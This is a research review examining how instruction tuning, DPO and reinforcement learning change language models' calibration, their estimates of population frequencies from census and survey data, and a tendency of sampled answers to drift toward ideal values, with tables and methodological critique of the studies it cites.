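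Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a theoretical reason to expect a pretrained model's confidence to match its accuracy. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could lower its average loss by moving some probability away from its most likely answer in those cases. Pretraining should make this simple correction, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Instruction tuning uses the same loss, but RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers do not, so nothing in them pushes the model to correct such an error.

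In over 650 experiments, researchers tested calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They drew fifty answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the one trained with DPO was clearly worse calibrated than both the base model and the one with only instruction tuning.

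The theory also predicts that reasoning can make a model miscalibrated, because the model often cannot predict its answer before working it out. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were indeed underconfident. They gave different answers on different attempts, but their most common answer was nearly always right.

Huang, Li and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through every stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. They emphasise that the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 63 to 852. Much of that increase came from the model giving more high-confidence answers overall. The error rate among all answers at that confidence level, calculated here from their figures, is a better measure of the change in calibration.

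| Stage | Questions answered with at least 95% confidence | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 14.4% | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 28.5% | 13% |

The base model was about as accurate as its confidence implied. Instruction tuning and DPO each weakened this match by a similar amount, and reinforcement learning then weakened it a little further. These results are only a rough guide because the paper's tables are inconsistent. They list 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for what appears to be the same base model, and they differ on whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy.

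The claim that RLHF does no further harm to calibration has the weakest support. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with *LoRA*, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. Their instruction-tuning experiments showed that LoRA limits damage to calibration. They also started RLHF from the model that had already had three passes of instruction tuning, so its calibration had less room to get worse.

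The effect of preference training also depends on its length and strength. In a separate experiment, Huang, Li and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B with DPO on 3,000 preference pairs. The share of questions with confident errors rose from 7.25% to 7.32% after one pass and to 10.82% after eight. When they capped how far training could push the chosen and rejected answers apart, the share was 7.00% after eight passes.

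A controlled comparison in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports Nakkiran and colleagues on the effect of the training objective. The paper reports training Qwen3 4B on the same data with supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised training gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.809. DPO behaved much like reinforcement learning. Qwen3 had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the result also suggests that supervised training can restore lost calibration.

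This result does not show that ordinary instruction tuning preserves calibration. The supervised training in this experiment covered the same seven kinds of task as the test and included practice in judging answers, while general example sets do neither. The studies are compatible if supervised training preserves calibration on questions like its examples but can damage it on others, and if nothing inherent in preference training favors preserving it on any kind of question.

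For models that reason before answering, the effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence, so a single calibration score can hide large differences. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left confidence poorly calibrated before the reasoning began but made it the most useful guide to which completed attempts were right. After training on a teacher model's feedback, confidence in completed attempts tended to be higher when they were wrong, and keeping only the confident ones made the final answers worse.

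### Narrow examples and label smoothing

The loss in instruction tuning rewards calibration only on the training examples. A model trained several times on a small set of similar examples can nearly memorize them. Near-total confidence is then justified on those examples, but it carries over to new questions where the model is much less accurate.

Zhu and colleagues found that training on Alpaca, a set of examples that OpenAI's GPT-3 generated from 175 human-written tasks, harmed a model's calibration more than training on an equally large sample of examples from thousands of volunteers. On MMLU, one pass over the volunteers' examples improved calibration, but later passes reversed the gain. The researchers think the variety of the volunteers' examples protected the model, though the two sets also differed in other ways.

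*Label smoothing* changes the target itself. Normally, the loss is lowest when the model gives the next token in an example a probability of 100%. With a smoothing rate s and a vocabulary of K tokens, the target becomes

1 − s + s/K for the example's token, and s/K for every other token.

At a rate of 0.1, the model does best by giving the example's token about 90% and spreading the other 10% evenly.

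Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, used this rate on three models and three example sets. Calibration error on MMLU fell in all nine combinations, and accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. Llama 3 8B's error fell from 0.050 to 0.012 with the Tülu 3 examples, and Gemma 2 2B's from 0.341 to 0.020. In the multilingual study, smoothing also reduced the error in every combination of model, examples and test.

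Smoothing helped much less in the smallest Llama models, which have 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng show mathematically that a model with a large vocabulary and a small internal representation is limited in how much probability it can concentrate on one token. Such models are less prone to overconfidence, so smoothing has less to correct.

Even where label smoothing works, it adds no information about the alternatives. In an example whose answer is "yellow", it raises the targets for "green" and "purple" by the same amount. It can therefore make a model appropriately less sure that bananas are yellow without teaching it which other colours bananas have.

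### Less varied features

Huang, Lu and Zeng also propose an explanation based on a model's *features*, the list of numbers it uses to represent the text so far before choosing a token. They use an earlier mathematical result that puts an upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data. The limit contains the term d/σ, where d is the number of features and σ is small when some features largely duplicate others. Earlier research found that fine-tuning makes features less varied, which shrinks σ and raises the limit.

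This plausibly explains why tuning in one language could affect confidence in another, but the argument is incomplete. A higher limit on the error allows a larger error but does not guarantee one. The researchers also rely on earlier work for the loss of variety, and they do not show that the models that lost the most variety became the worst calibrated.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points if it guesses and zero if it says "I don't know". Guessing never lowers the expected score, so developers who train and select models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

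Subtracting points for errors would change the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they claim to be sure. Under the usual scoring, a guess labelled "20% sure" earns as much as the same guess labelled "certain". To encourage accurate percentages, a score has to depend on the percentage. The *Brier score* does this by penalising the squared distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

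p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q²,

and that is smallest when q equals p. A model trained on this score would do best by writing "20%" next to an answer that has a 20% chance of being right.

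## How well tuned models estimate frequencies in populations

Some 50-year-old American men earn more than $50,000 a year and others don't, so when a model is asked whether one of them does, the best possible answer is the share who do. Researchers can check that answer against a census or survey, which makes the question a test of outcome calibration. Somebody's date of birth, by contrast, is a fixed fact, so a model that knew enough would be certain of it.

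The results of the main tests seem to conflict on how post-training affects these estimates. Tuned models did worse than base models in one test and about as well or better in another. In a third, the result depended on how much the people surveyed agreed with each other. Much of the conflict comes from how researchers obtained the estimates. Some read token probabilities, some asked for percentages, and some read token probabilities from base models but asked tuned models for percentages.

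### Predicting incomes from census records

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, turned records from the 2018 American Community Survey into short descriptions of individuals, each listing ten facts such as age, sex and place of birth. The model then chose between "Below $50,000" and "Above $50,000", labelled A and B. The researchers took its token probabilities for the two letters and computed a score,

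r = P(above) / (P(above) + P(below)),

which they averaged over both orders of the options because models often favour one letter. They collected these scores for 160,000 people from 17 models, including eight pairs of base and tuned models.

They measured calibration error by comparing the scores with people's actual incomes. They also computed AUROC, which here is the chance that a random high earner gets a higher score than a random low earner.

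Every model with at least 8 billion parameters was good at ranking people by how likely they were to earn more than $50,000, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 0.79 after training on 1.5 million of the records. But the models' scores were badly calibrated. Base models' scores clustered around 50%, which understated how much the descriptions revealed, while tuned models often gave scores near 0% or 100%. Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.86 both before and after tuning, but its average confidence went from 7 points below its accuracy to 22 points above it. The tuned Gemma models were the extreme case. They predicted with high confidence that nearly everybody earned more than $50,000, and were right about only 37% of them.

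Tuning spread the scores out even when the descriptions contained very little information about income. In another test with Mixtral 8x7B, the researchers started with only race and place of birth, then added two facts at a time. Both the base and tuned versions gave less confident scores when they had fewer facts. But the standard deviation ranged from 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned scores, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base scores. The small spread of the base scores on short descriptions is not much of a strength, since they hardly varied even with the longest descriptions.

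### Asking for the percentage

Cruz and colleagues also asked the models to write out the probability that each person earned more than $50,000. They repeated both methods for four other facts in the census records. The table shows the average calibration error for the eight pairs of models, calculated here from the published results for each model.

| Outcome | Base, token probabilities | Tuned, token probabilities | Base, stated | Tuned, stated |
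|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns over $50,000 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Has a job | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Has changed address | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Has a long commute | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Has public health insurance | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Tuning usually seems to make a model's estimates worse when they are measured by token probabilities, but when they are measured by the percentages the model states, tuning seems to leave the estimates for income unchanged and improve all the others.

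Results varied widely around the averages. Asking GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version, to state a number reduced its error from 0.24 to 0.05 on income, but only from 0.28 to 0.23 on employment. The model with the lowest error also differed from task to task, so anyone relying on such estimates needs some real data to check them against.

Stated percentages also ranked people slightly less well on four of the five tasks. Models tend to repeat the same few numbers, which gives many people identical scores.

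These results look better than those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that tuned models' stated percentages were very poorly calibrated. But they had asked each model to state its confidence in an answer presented as its own. Estimating a stranger's income may be easier because the model has no previous answer to justify.

### National averages and particular groups

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader test than five facts from one census survey. It has 169 tasks from ten US data sources on subjects such as health, drug use, debt, jobs and arrests. In 75 of the tasks, the model estimates how one thing varies with one other, such as marijuana use with age. In the other 94, it estimates how a yes-or-no outcome varies with two to five things at once, such as diabetes with age, sex and income. Answering a person who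 asks a chatbot how likely someone like them is to have diabetes requires the second kind of knowledge.

The researchers obtained estimates in two ways. They asked questions such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and compared the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". They also asked the model to choose the probability from 22 options, most of them ranges five percentage points wide.

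To score a task, they first add up the model's errors over all groups x and outcomes y, giving larger groups more weight:

D = Σ P(x) · Σ |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|,

where P is the real distribution and Q is the model's. They then compare this with the error of an uninformed guess:

score = 100 · max(0, 1 − D_model / D_guess).

The guess gives every option the same probability. For the yes-or-no tasks with several conditions, the researchers also try always guessing the more common outcome, and use whichever guess has the smaller error. A model gets full marks if its error is no larger than the survey's sampling error.

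Suppose that 25% of younger adults and 15% of older adults smoke, and that the two groups are equally large (invented figures). Estimating 0% for both groups is off by 20 points on average, and estimating 50% for both is off by 30, so the baseline is the smaller error, 20 points. A model that estimates 30% for younger adults and 20% for older adults is off by 5 points, which is 75% below the baseline, so it scores 75.

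The table shows the best average scores among the models whose weights are public.

| | One condition (75 tasks) | Two to five conditions (94 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probability | 41 | 33 |

Stating the probability roughly doubled the best score, which agrees with the census results, but the scores are still low. Plečko and colleagues calculated that giving the true national average for each outcome, for every group, would score 46 on 63 of the tasks with several conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the public models on those tasks, but the researchers say that treating 46 as the new zero would leave every model close to zero. They also gave GPT-4.1 web access for eleven tasks on which it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again.

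The national average is a demanding standard, since few people know the exact share of Americans who have used cocaine. It also hides that models may be fairly good at estimating differences between groups. In the smoking example, a model that estimates 45% for younger adults and 35% for older ones gets the difference exactly right but scores zero, because both estimates are off by 20 points. A guess of 20% for both groups scores 75, even though it misses the difference entirely.

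Some evidence suggests that models make this kind of error. The census models ranked people well but gave them badly calibrated scores. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, also argue that models can correctly predict that younger people like sports cars more than middle-aged people do, but misestimate how many people like them. They tested three models on 100 questions from five surveys, and measured how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the real answers. The average distance was 0.81 to 0.95 using the models' token probabilities without further training, and 0.135 using the answers of a small sample of real respondents.

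Training the models on that sample brought the distance to between 0.12 and 0.14. Further training them to shift their answers consistently from one group to another reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.11. The second gain is only modest evidence about what the models had already learned, because combining information across groups also helps ordinary statistical methods.

Plečko and colleagues instead trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on short stories about individuals. They had a model write 2,500 stories about people from a drug survey and 2,500 about people from a health survey, each including all the relevant facts about the person, even which drugs they had never tried. Such stories have almost no reporting bias, because they mention the ordinary as reliably as the unusual. But the training helped little. On the drug survey, Llama's stated probabilities improved on six of the ten tasks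 with one condition, and Mistral's on three. Neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks with more conditions. This is a weak test, because the models were small and narrow groups appear in very few of the stories. Still, it suggests that models don't easily learn percentages from unbiased text about individuals.

Models may learn more from published percentages. They did best on arrests, census questions, university degrees and occupations. For three of these four sources, the exact statistics behind the questions are on public websites. The researchers found no sign of memorisation, but their method tests whether a model recognises the question, and a model could have been trained on a table of the statistics without ever seeing the question.

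### Comparing base and tuned models

On the 94 tasks with several conditions, Plečko and colleagues also compared five tuned models with their base versions. Every tuned model scored at least as well overall as its base version. Tuning raised some task scores from zero and lowered others, mainly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. The researchers concluded that tuning makes no substantial difference. This comparison can miss a lot, however, because scores cannot fall below zero. If an estimate already scored zero, tuning could make it much worse without changing its score.

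*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from 20 data sets, which included opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option an equal share scores zero on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

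Allowing models to reason at greater length hardly changed their scores. Across eight models, scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. All the models in this benchmark and in Plečko and colleagues' benchmark date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models and grouped the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured this by *normalised entropy*, the entropy of people's answers divided by the highest value possible for that number of options. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly divided. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly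 76 to 24. Above that level, tuning lowered scores.

Hu and colleagues think this pattern occurs because preference training concentrates a model's answers. But their comparison has a serious problem because they took the base models' estimates from token probabilities and the tuned models' estimates from stated percentages. Each difference therefore reflects both the tuning and the change in method.

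They had a good reason for this choice. When they also scored several tuned models by token probability, every one did far worse than with stated percentages, and many scored well below zero. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a tuned model can state a frequency that doesn't match its own answer probabilities. Comparing models by token probability alone would also have made tuning look much more harmful.

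Hedging may also explain much of the base models' advantage on divided questions. A model that always gave every option an equal share would score close to 100 on evenly divided questions and well below zero on one-sided ones, even if it couldn't tell them apart. Most of the base models had overall scores not far from zero, and the base models in the census test stayed close to 50%.

### What the causal analysis can separate

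Hu and colleagues tried to separate the harm done by concentrated answers from the other effects of tuning. They fitted two equations:

entropy of the model's prediction = a · tuned + controls,

score = c · tuned + b · entropy of the model's prediction + controls.

The variable "tuned" is 1 for tuned models and 0 for base models. The controls are the entropy of people's answers, the model family and the data set. Tuning lowered the entropy of predictions by 0.11 (a), and each extra unit of that entropy was associated with 15.60 more points (b). Their product is a loss of 1.74 points, allowing for rounding. The remaining effect of tuning (c) was a gain of 6.46 points, so the total effect was a gain of 4.72 points.

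The researchers attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction-following and a better grasp of the group described in the prompt. But some of those points could equally come from asking the tuned models for percentages, since that change alone raised their scores so much. The equations also assume that extra entropy has the same effect on every question. The researchers' main result suggests that it helps on divided questions and hurts on one-sided ones, so the 1.74 points are an average of opposite effects.

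OLMo 2 allows a cleaner comparison because Hu and colleagues scored versions from each stage of its training. For every version after the base model, they took the estimates from the percentages written in its output.

| OLMo 2 | Base (token probabilities) | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
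| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

DPO made the smallest model's stated percentages less accurate but improved those of the two larger ones, by 30 points for the 13B model and 8.5 for the 32B model. The 13B model's score after instruction tuning is unusually low, so part of its recovery may only reflect a better response to the request for percentages. Even so, preference training doesn't always make a model's stated frequencies less accurate, although it usually narrows the range of answers the model gives.

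### Whether debiasing lowers the scores

Developers also train models to avoid stereotypes, which could make them less willing to report real differences between groups. Plečko and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the 118 tasks that mention sex or race with the 51 that don't. Most models did slightly better on the second set, but scores were low on both, so debiasing is unlikely to explain the poor results overall. The comparison is weak evidence about what debiasing does, because the two sets of tasks differ in other ways and the researchers did not compare the same model with and without debiasing.

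Even the best models scored very low, often below zero, when Hu and colleagues had them predict how people answer questions about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies. They suggest that safety training makes models reluctant to represent such views. That is plausible, but it is harder to explain this way why the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, or why GPT-4.1 scored 61.9, far above its average, on a set of questions about right-wing authoritarianism.

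When the prompt described a particular group instead of the general population, the scores of the five best models fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average. The drop was about 10 points for groups defined by how religious people are, but only 1.2 for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

### Populations made of simulated people

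Some researchers want a model to stand in for many separate people, which takes more than a good estimate of the overall percentages. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do. For one experiment, people had picked which of 88 colours they most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". Each person answered twice for every word, so the researchers could separate differences between people from one person's changes of mind.

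The researchers ran the same task on ten open models and simulated different individuals by raising the temperature or changing the prompt. On their measure of how much individuals differ, people scored 15.82, and no model came close. Preference-trained versions usually scored no higher than versions without that training. Gemma was the exception, when they varied the temperature.

A second experiment used questions comparing animals or American politicians, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Only a few models reached the human level of variety, and none of those had gone through preference training. Putting unrelated, shuffled text in the prompt increased variety more than describing a different person each time, which suggests that some of the variety was noise.

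Preference training therefore reduced variety that was mostly too low already. Murthy and colleagues never asked the models to estimate how many people associate chalk with white, so their results are also compatible with the models estimating such percentages well.

### Knowing, stating and sampling

To answer as a population would, a model has to estimate accurately how common each answer is and also give each answer that often. Tuned models seem to fail more at the second task than at the first. The clearest example is GPT-4o in the tests by Jang and colleagues. The prompt contained the percentages, so a poor estimate could not have caused the failure.

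Post-training tends to improve the percentages a model states and worsen the estimates read from its token probabilities. The wording of the requests explains part of this difference, as Wagner and Abend's distinction between predicting an answer and estimating a distribution would suggest. To read token probabilities, Hu and colleagues told the model that it was a group of people and asked it to choose one option, so naming the majority's choice was a sensible reply. To get stated percentages, they asked for the distribution itself.

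Different training examples can produce the opposite pattern. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5 by token probability in Hu and colleagues' tests, compared with 1.2 for its base model. Centaur did best on questions that divided people, while the ordinary tuned version, which stated percentages, scored 16.6 and did best where people agreed. Centaur's training examples include different people's answers to the same problem, so it predicts those answers best by matching how often people chose each one.

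Tuned models that state percentages do better in most of these tests, but their estimates for particular groups are still often less accurate than simply using the national average.

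## When the normal case drifts toward the ideal case

A model's answers can centre on the wrong value as well as vary too little. People's idea of a normal amount of television falls between the amount they think others watch and the amount they think is ideal. Some experiments suggest that language models' answers also shift toward an ideal. Preference training could strengthen this tendency because it rewards answers that people approve of.

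### What people count as normal

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. About a third estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and the rest gave a normal amount. For daily hours of television, the mean answers were 4.0 for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for normal. For lies told in a week, they were 24, 3 and 8. The normal amount fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 quantities. One exception was the amount of money people cheat on their taxes, for which the normal amount was slightly above the average.

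One objection is that the word "normal" is ambiguous. Keller argues in *A new 'normal'* that it has both a statistical sense and a normative one. If so, some participants may have given the average and others the ideal, and the mean of their answers would fall between the two even if no participant's idea of normality combined them.

Bear and Knobe's other experiments partly answer this because they don't all rely on the word. In one, people rated short descriptions of grandmothers, cars, salads and other things. They rated a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories as more prototypical than one who sometimes gets grumpy, but the grumpy one as more average. Averageness alone accounted for 50% of the variation in these prototype ratings, and averageness and idealness together for 87%. However, one of the three questions behind the prototype ratings was how "good" an example each description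 was, and the word "good" invites approval.

People can also judge what is common without leaning toward the ideal. In *The Development of the “First Thing That Comes to Mind”*, adults learned whether being longer or shorter made an invented tool better. The first length that came to mind was skewed toward the better tools, but their predictions about a random sample were not. Children aged six to nine leaned toward the better tools in both tasks.

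Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, and in its expanded final version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), looked for the same pattern in language models. They describe an earlier experiment in which 1,200 people saw 100 amounts of an invented activity, each with a health grade, and then gave the first amount that came to mind. The formula that best fitted the answers was

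P(x) ∝ f(x) · e^(v(x)),

where f(x) is how often the amount x occurred and v(x) is how good it was. The policy that RLHF aims for has the same form, with the reference model's probabilities in place of f and the reward divided by β in place of v.

### Moving a distribution and narrowing it

This formula can move the centre of a distribution without narrowing it, while sharpening can narrow it without moving the centre. Suppose a model's answers about daily television form a bell curve with a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 1.5, and each hour less earns an answer 0.05 more reward (invented figures). With β at 0.1, the best policy is another bell curve of exactly the same width. Its mean is lower by

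(0.05 / 0.1) × 1.5² ≈ 1.1 hours,

which puts it at about 2.9. Sharpening the original curve with an exponent of 3 instead leaves the mean at 4 and cuts the standard deviation to about 0.9. A researcher who measured only variety would miss the first change, and one who measured only the average would miss the second.

Sharpening toward the most common answer is harder to tell apart from drift toward the ideal when a distribution is lopsided. If most people get no parking tickets in a year and a few get many, the average is above zero, but the most common number is zero, which is also the ideal. Sharpening then moves the answers toward zero, so a model that simply gives the most common number would seem to favour good behaviour.

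### An invented hobby

Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" so that they could control what a model treated as average and as ideal. They gave GPT-4 100 people's glubbing hours, which averaged about 45, with a grade beside each number. In one version, doctors recommended glubbing and higher numbers got better grades, while in another, doctors warned against it and lower numbers did. In a neutral version, numbers near the average got the best grades. They then had GPT-4 either report the average or pick a number, 100 times each.

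The reported averages were almost exactly 45 in all three versions. The picked numbers averaged 46.7 when more was better, 36.5 when less was better and 45.0 in the neutral version. Across ten wordings of the request, GPT-4's picks were 1.5 to 2.8 hours above its reported average when more was better, and 1.3 to 5.9 hours below it when less was better. Even when GPT-4 was told to make sure the number followed the distribution, its picks were off by 2 to 3 hours in the expected directions. In this respect its answers resembled the children's more than the adults'.

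The downward pull may be larger partly because glubbing is safe "for a few minutes every week" in that prompt. The phrase suggests a small number, and the version recommending glubbing has no equivalent. Picking a healthy number after reading medical advice is also fairly reasonable.

The table gives the mean pick for six models, with the standard deviation in brackets. The numbers in the prompts had a standard deviation of about 15.

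| Model | Less is better | Neutral | More is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 (18.2) | 44.5 (18.4) | 46.1 (24.6) |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.4 (17.2) | 44.5 (16.3) | 46.7 (4.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 (5.4) | 44.2 (5.6) | 54.0 (4.8) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 (6.1) | 43.8 (8.1) | 54.2 (4.9) |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 (4.1) | 44.9 (6.1) | 46.6 (4.7) |
| GPT-4 at temperature 0 | 36.0 (2.0) | 44.4 (2.0) | 46.6 (2.0) |

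When less was better, Llama 2's answers shifted by about eight hours without narrowing, while GPT-3.5's shifted by about as much and were also much too narrow. Not every model consistently shifted toward the ideal, since Mistral and Mixtral shifted strongly toward it when more was better but slightly away from it when less was better. Because the prompt supplied the values, the experiment shows that models respond to values they have just read, but not which values they acquired in training.

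### Real quantities and the number three

For real quantities, the model has to supply both the average and the ideal. In the 2024 draft, researchers asked GPT-4 for each of these, and separately for the first number that came to mind, on 40 everyday quantities. For 24 of the 36 quantities they could analyse, that first number was on the ideal side of the average. But GPT-4 gave strange numbers, such as 3.7 for calories consumed in a day, 3.2 for hours of sleep and 3.6 for daily phone checks.

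The draft's result is no evidence of a pull toward the ideal. By this report's calculation from the draft's figures, a program that answered "3" to every question would have been on the ideal side of the average for 26 of the 36, because most of the ideals were below the average and most of the averages were above 3.

The final version covers about 500 quantities in areas such as health, money, travel and pets, and the prompts for a sample are worded more naturally, as in "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" After the researchers excluded failed prompts and quantities whose average and ideal were the same, GPT-4's answer was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the remaining 444 quantities, or 68%.

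This wording makes it less likely that a habit of naming small numbers explains the result, but the paper does not rule it out. It lists the 500 quantities without the models' answers. For the older set, its appendix reports the answers near 3, and at temperature zero every answer was between 2 and 4. The prompts printed for that set use the phrase "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day", which is the request for the ideal without the word "ideal". A model could easily interpret that as a request for a recommendation. One of the 500 quantities is also worded this way, as the amount of emergency savings "recommended for a person".

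Analyzing quantities with high ideals separately from those with low ones would help show whether the ideal itself influences a model's answers. A model that tends to name small numbers, or the most common value of a skewed distribution, would lean toward the ideal only where the ideal is low. If the ideal itself influences the answers, the model should also give higher answers about exercise and books, where the ideal is high.

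A smaller medical test avoids the problem with small numbers, because GPT-4's answers were all plausible. The researchers had it act as a doctor and estimate recovery times from 35 lists of symptoms. In 26 of the 35 cases, its estimate was on the ideal side of its own average, usually because it was shorter. For fever, chills, shortness of breath and skin sores, its average was 4.1 weeks, its ideal 2.5 and its estimate 2.7. Some gaps may only be rounding, because in four cases the average was a figure such as 12.5 weeks and the ideal and the estimate were both the whole number just below it. Still, this test is better evidence than the older list of everyday quantities.

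The researchers also found practically no correlation (−0.02) between GPT-4's and people's pulls toward the ideal across everyday quantities. They concluded that the model's values differ from people's. The comparison used the answers near 3, so it is weak evidence about values. The stated ideals are better evidence. GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19 of the quantities, while people's average answer was zero for only one. For example, people put the ideal share of high school students who drink underage at about 14%, and GPT-4 put it at zero.

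### Prototype ratings

Sivaprasad and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Bear and Knobe's 48 descriptions. Its prototype rating was on the ideal side of its averageness rating for 39 of the 46 descriptions they counted. In one extreme case, on a scale up to 7, GPT-4 rated a two-month tour of Europe with private limousines 0 as an average vacation, 7 as an ideal one and 6.3 as a prototypical one.

The word "good" explains some of this, as it does with people. A car that runs on vegetable oil and solar power scored 6.5 as a "good example" of a car but only 1.5 as a "prototypical example". The limousine tour still scored 5.5 when the question used the word "prototypical", so the wording doesn't explain all of it. The correlation with people's pulls was 0.33 here, modest but clearly higher than for the everyday quantities.

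GPT-4 correctly rated the limousine tour as not at all average, so these ratings don't show that it misjudges how common such vacations are. The risk is that someone who asks for a typical vacation gets something closer to that tour.

### Base models and tuned models

The final version reports that the pull toward the ideal grows with model size and with post-training. It compares five pairs of base and tuned models, all from Meta's Llama family. The table shows how often each model's sample was on the ideal side of that model's own average.

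| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The tuned model has the higher figure in every pair. The average rises from 62% to 69%, so about two thirds of the tuned models' excess over 50% was present before tuning. The researchers reasonably infer that pretraining produces most of the effect and post-training adds to it.

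But the comparison is weak evidence about what post-training does. With several hundred quantities, chance alone makes each percentage uncertain by two or three points, and some of the differences are not much larger. The tuned models had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. The results for Claude, Mistral 7B and Mixtral don't help, because the paper gives each the same percentage as one of the Llama models and an almost identical p-value, which looks like a copying error.

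The measure has two further problems. It records only which side of the average a sample is on, so a small lean counts as much as a large one. Each model also supplies its own average and ideal, so tuning could raise the percentage by changing the stated average without changing the samples. A less capable model may also give more erratic numbers, which would land on either side about equally often and bring its percentage closer to 50%. That could explain some of the apparent growth with size and tuning. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025) says its researchers have separated the possible sources of the ideals "only coarsely so far".

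*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) gives indirect evidence from a much larger comparison. The study compared the token probabilities of 120 pairs of base and tuned models with 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons, and it still did better about five times as often as the tuned model when both received identical prompts. But the tuned model predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. It also usually did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history to react to.

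The researchers conclude that tuned models predict how people should act, which works until people start bluffing and retaliating. In the one-off games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The average correlation was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models.

A general loss of ability doesn't easily explain this pattern, since the tuned models won some of the tests. But the equilibrium differs from what raters approve of. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, while Shapira and colleagues describe approved answers as cooperative and fair. Their main measure, correlation, also wouldn't change if a model overestimated cooperation by the same amount in every situation. The results therefore show that tuning changes how well models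 track people's reactions to events, but they don't show that it moves the models' average prediction toward an ideal.

### How approval could move the centre

Suppose raters compare two answers about how much television a person watches, and some prefer the amount that sounds more sensible. Preference training would lower the model's average answer, as in the bell-curve example, even if no rater meant to misrepresent how much people watch. Instruction tuning could have the same effect if the people who write example answers tend to describe sensible habits.

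But training text could produce the lean toward the ideal without any raters. Articles about sleep, calories or screen time often state recommended amounts, and a base model could learn to give those too readily. This would fit the lean in the base Llama models.

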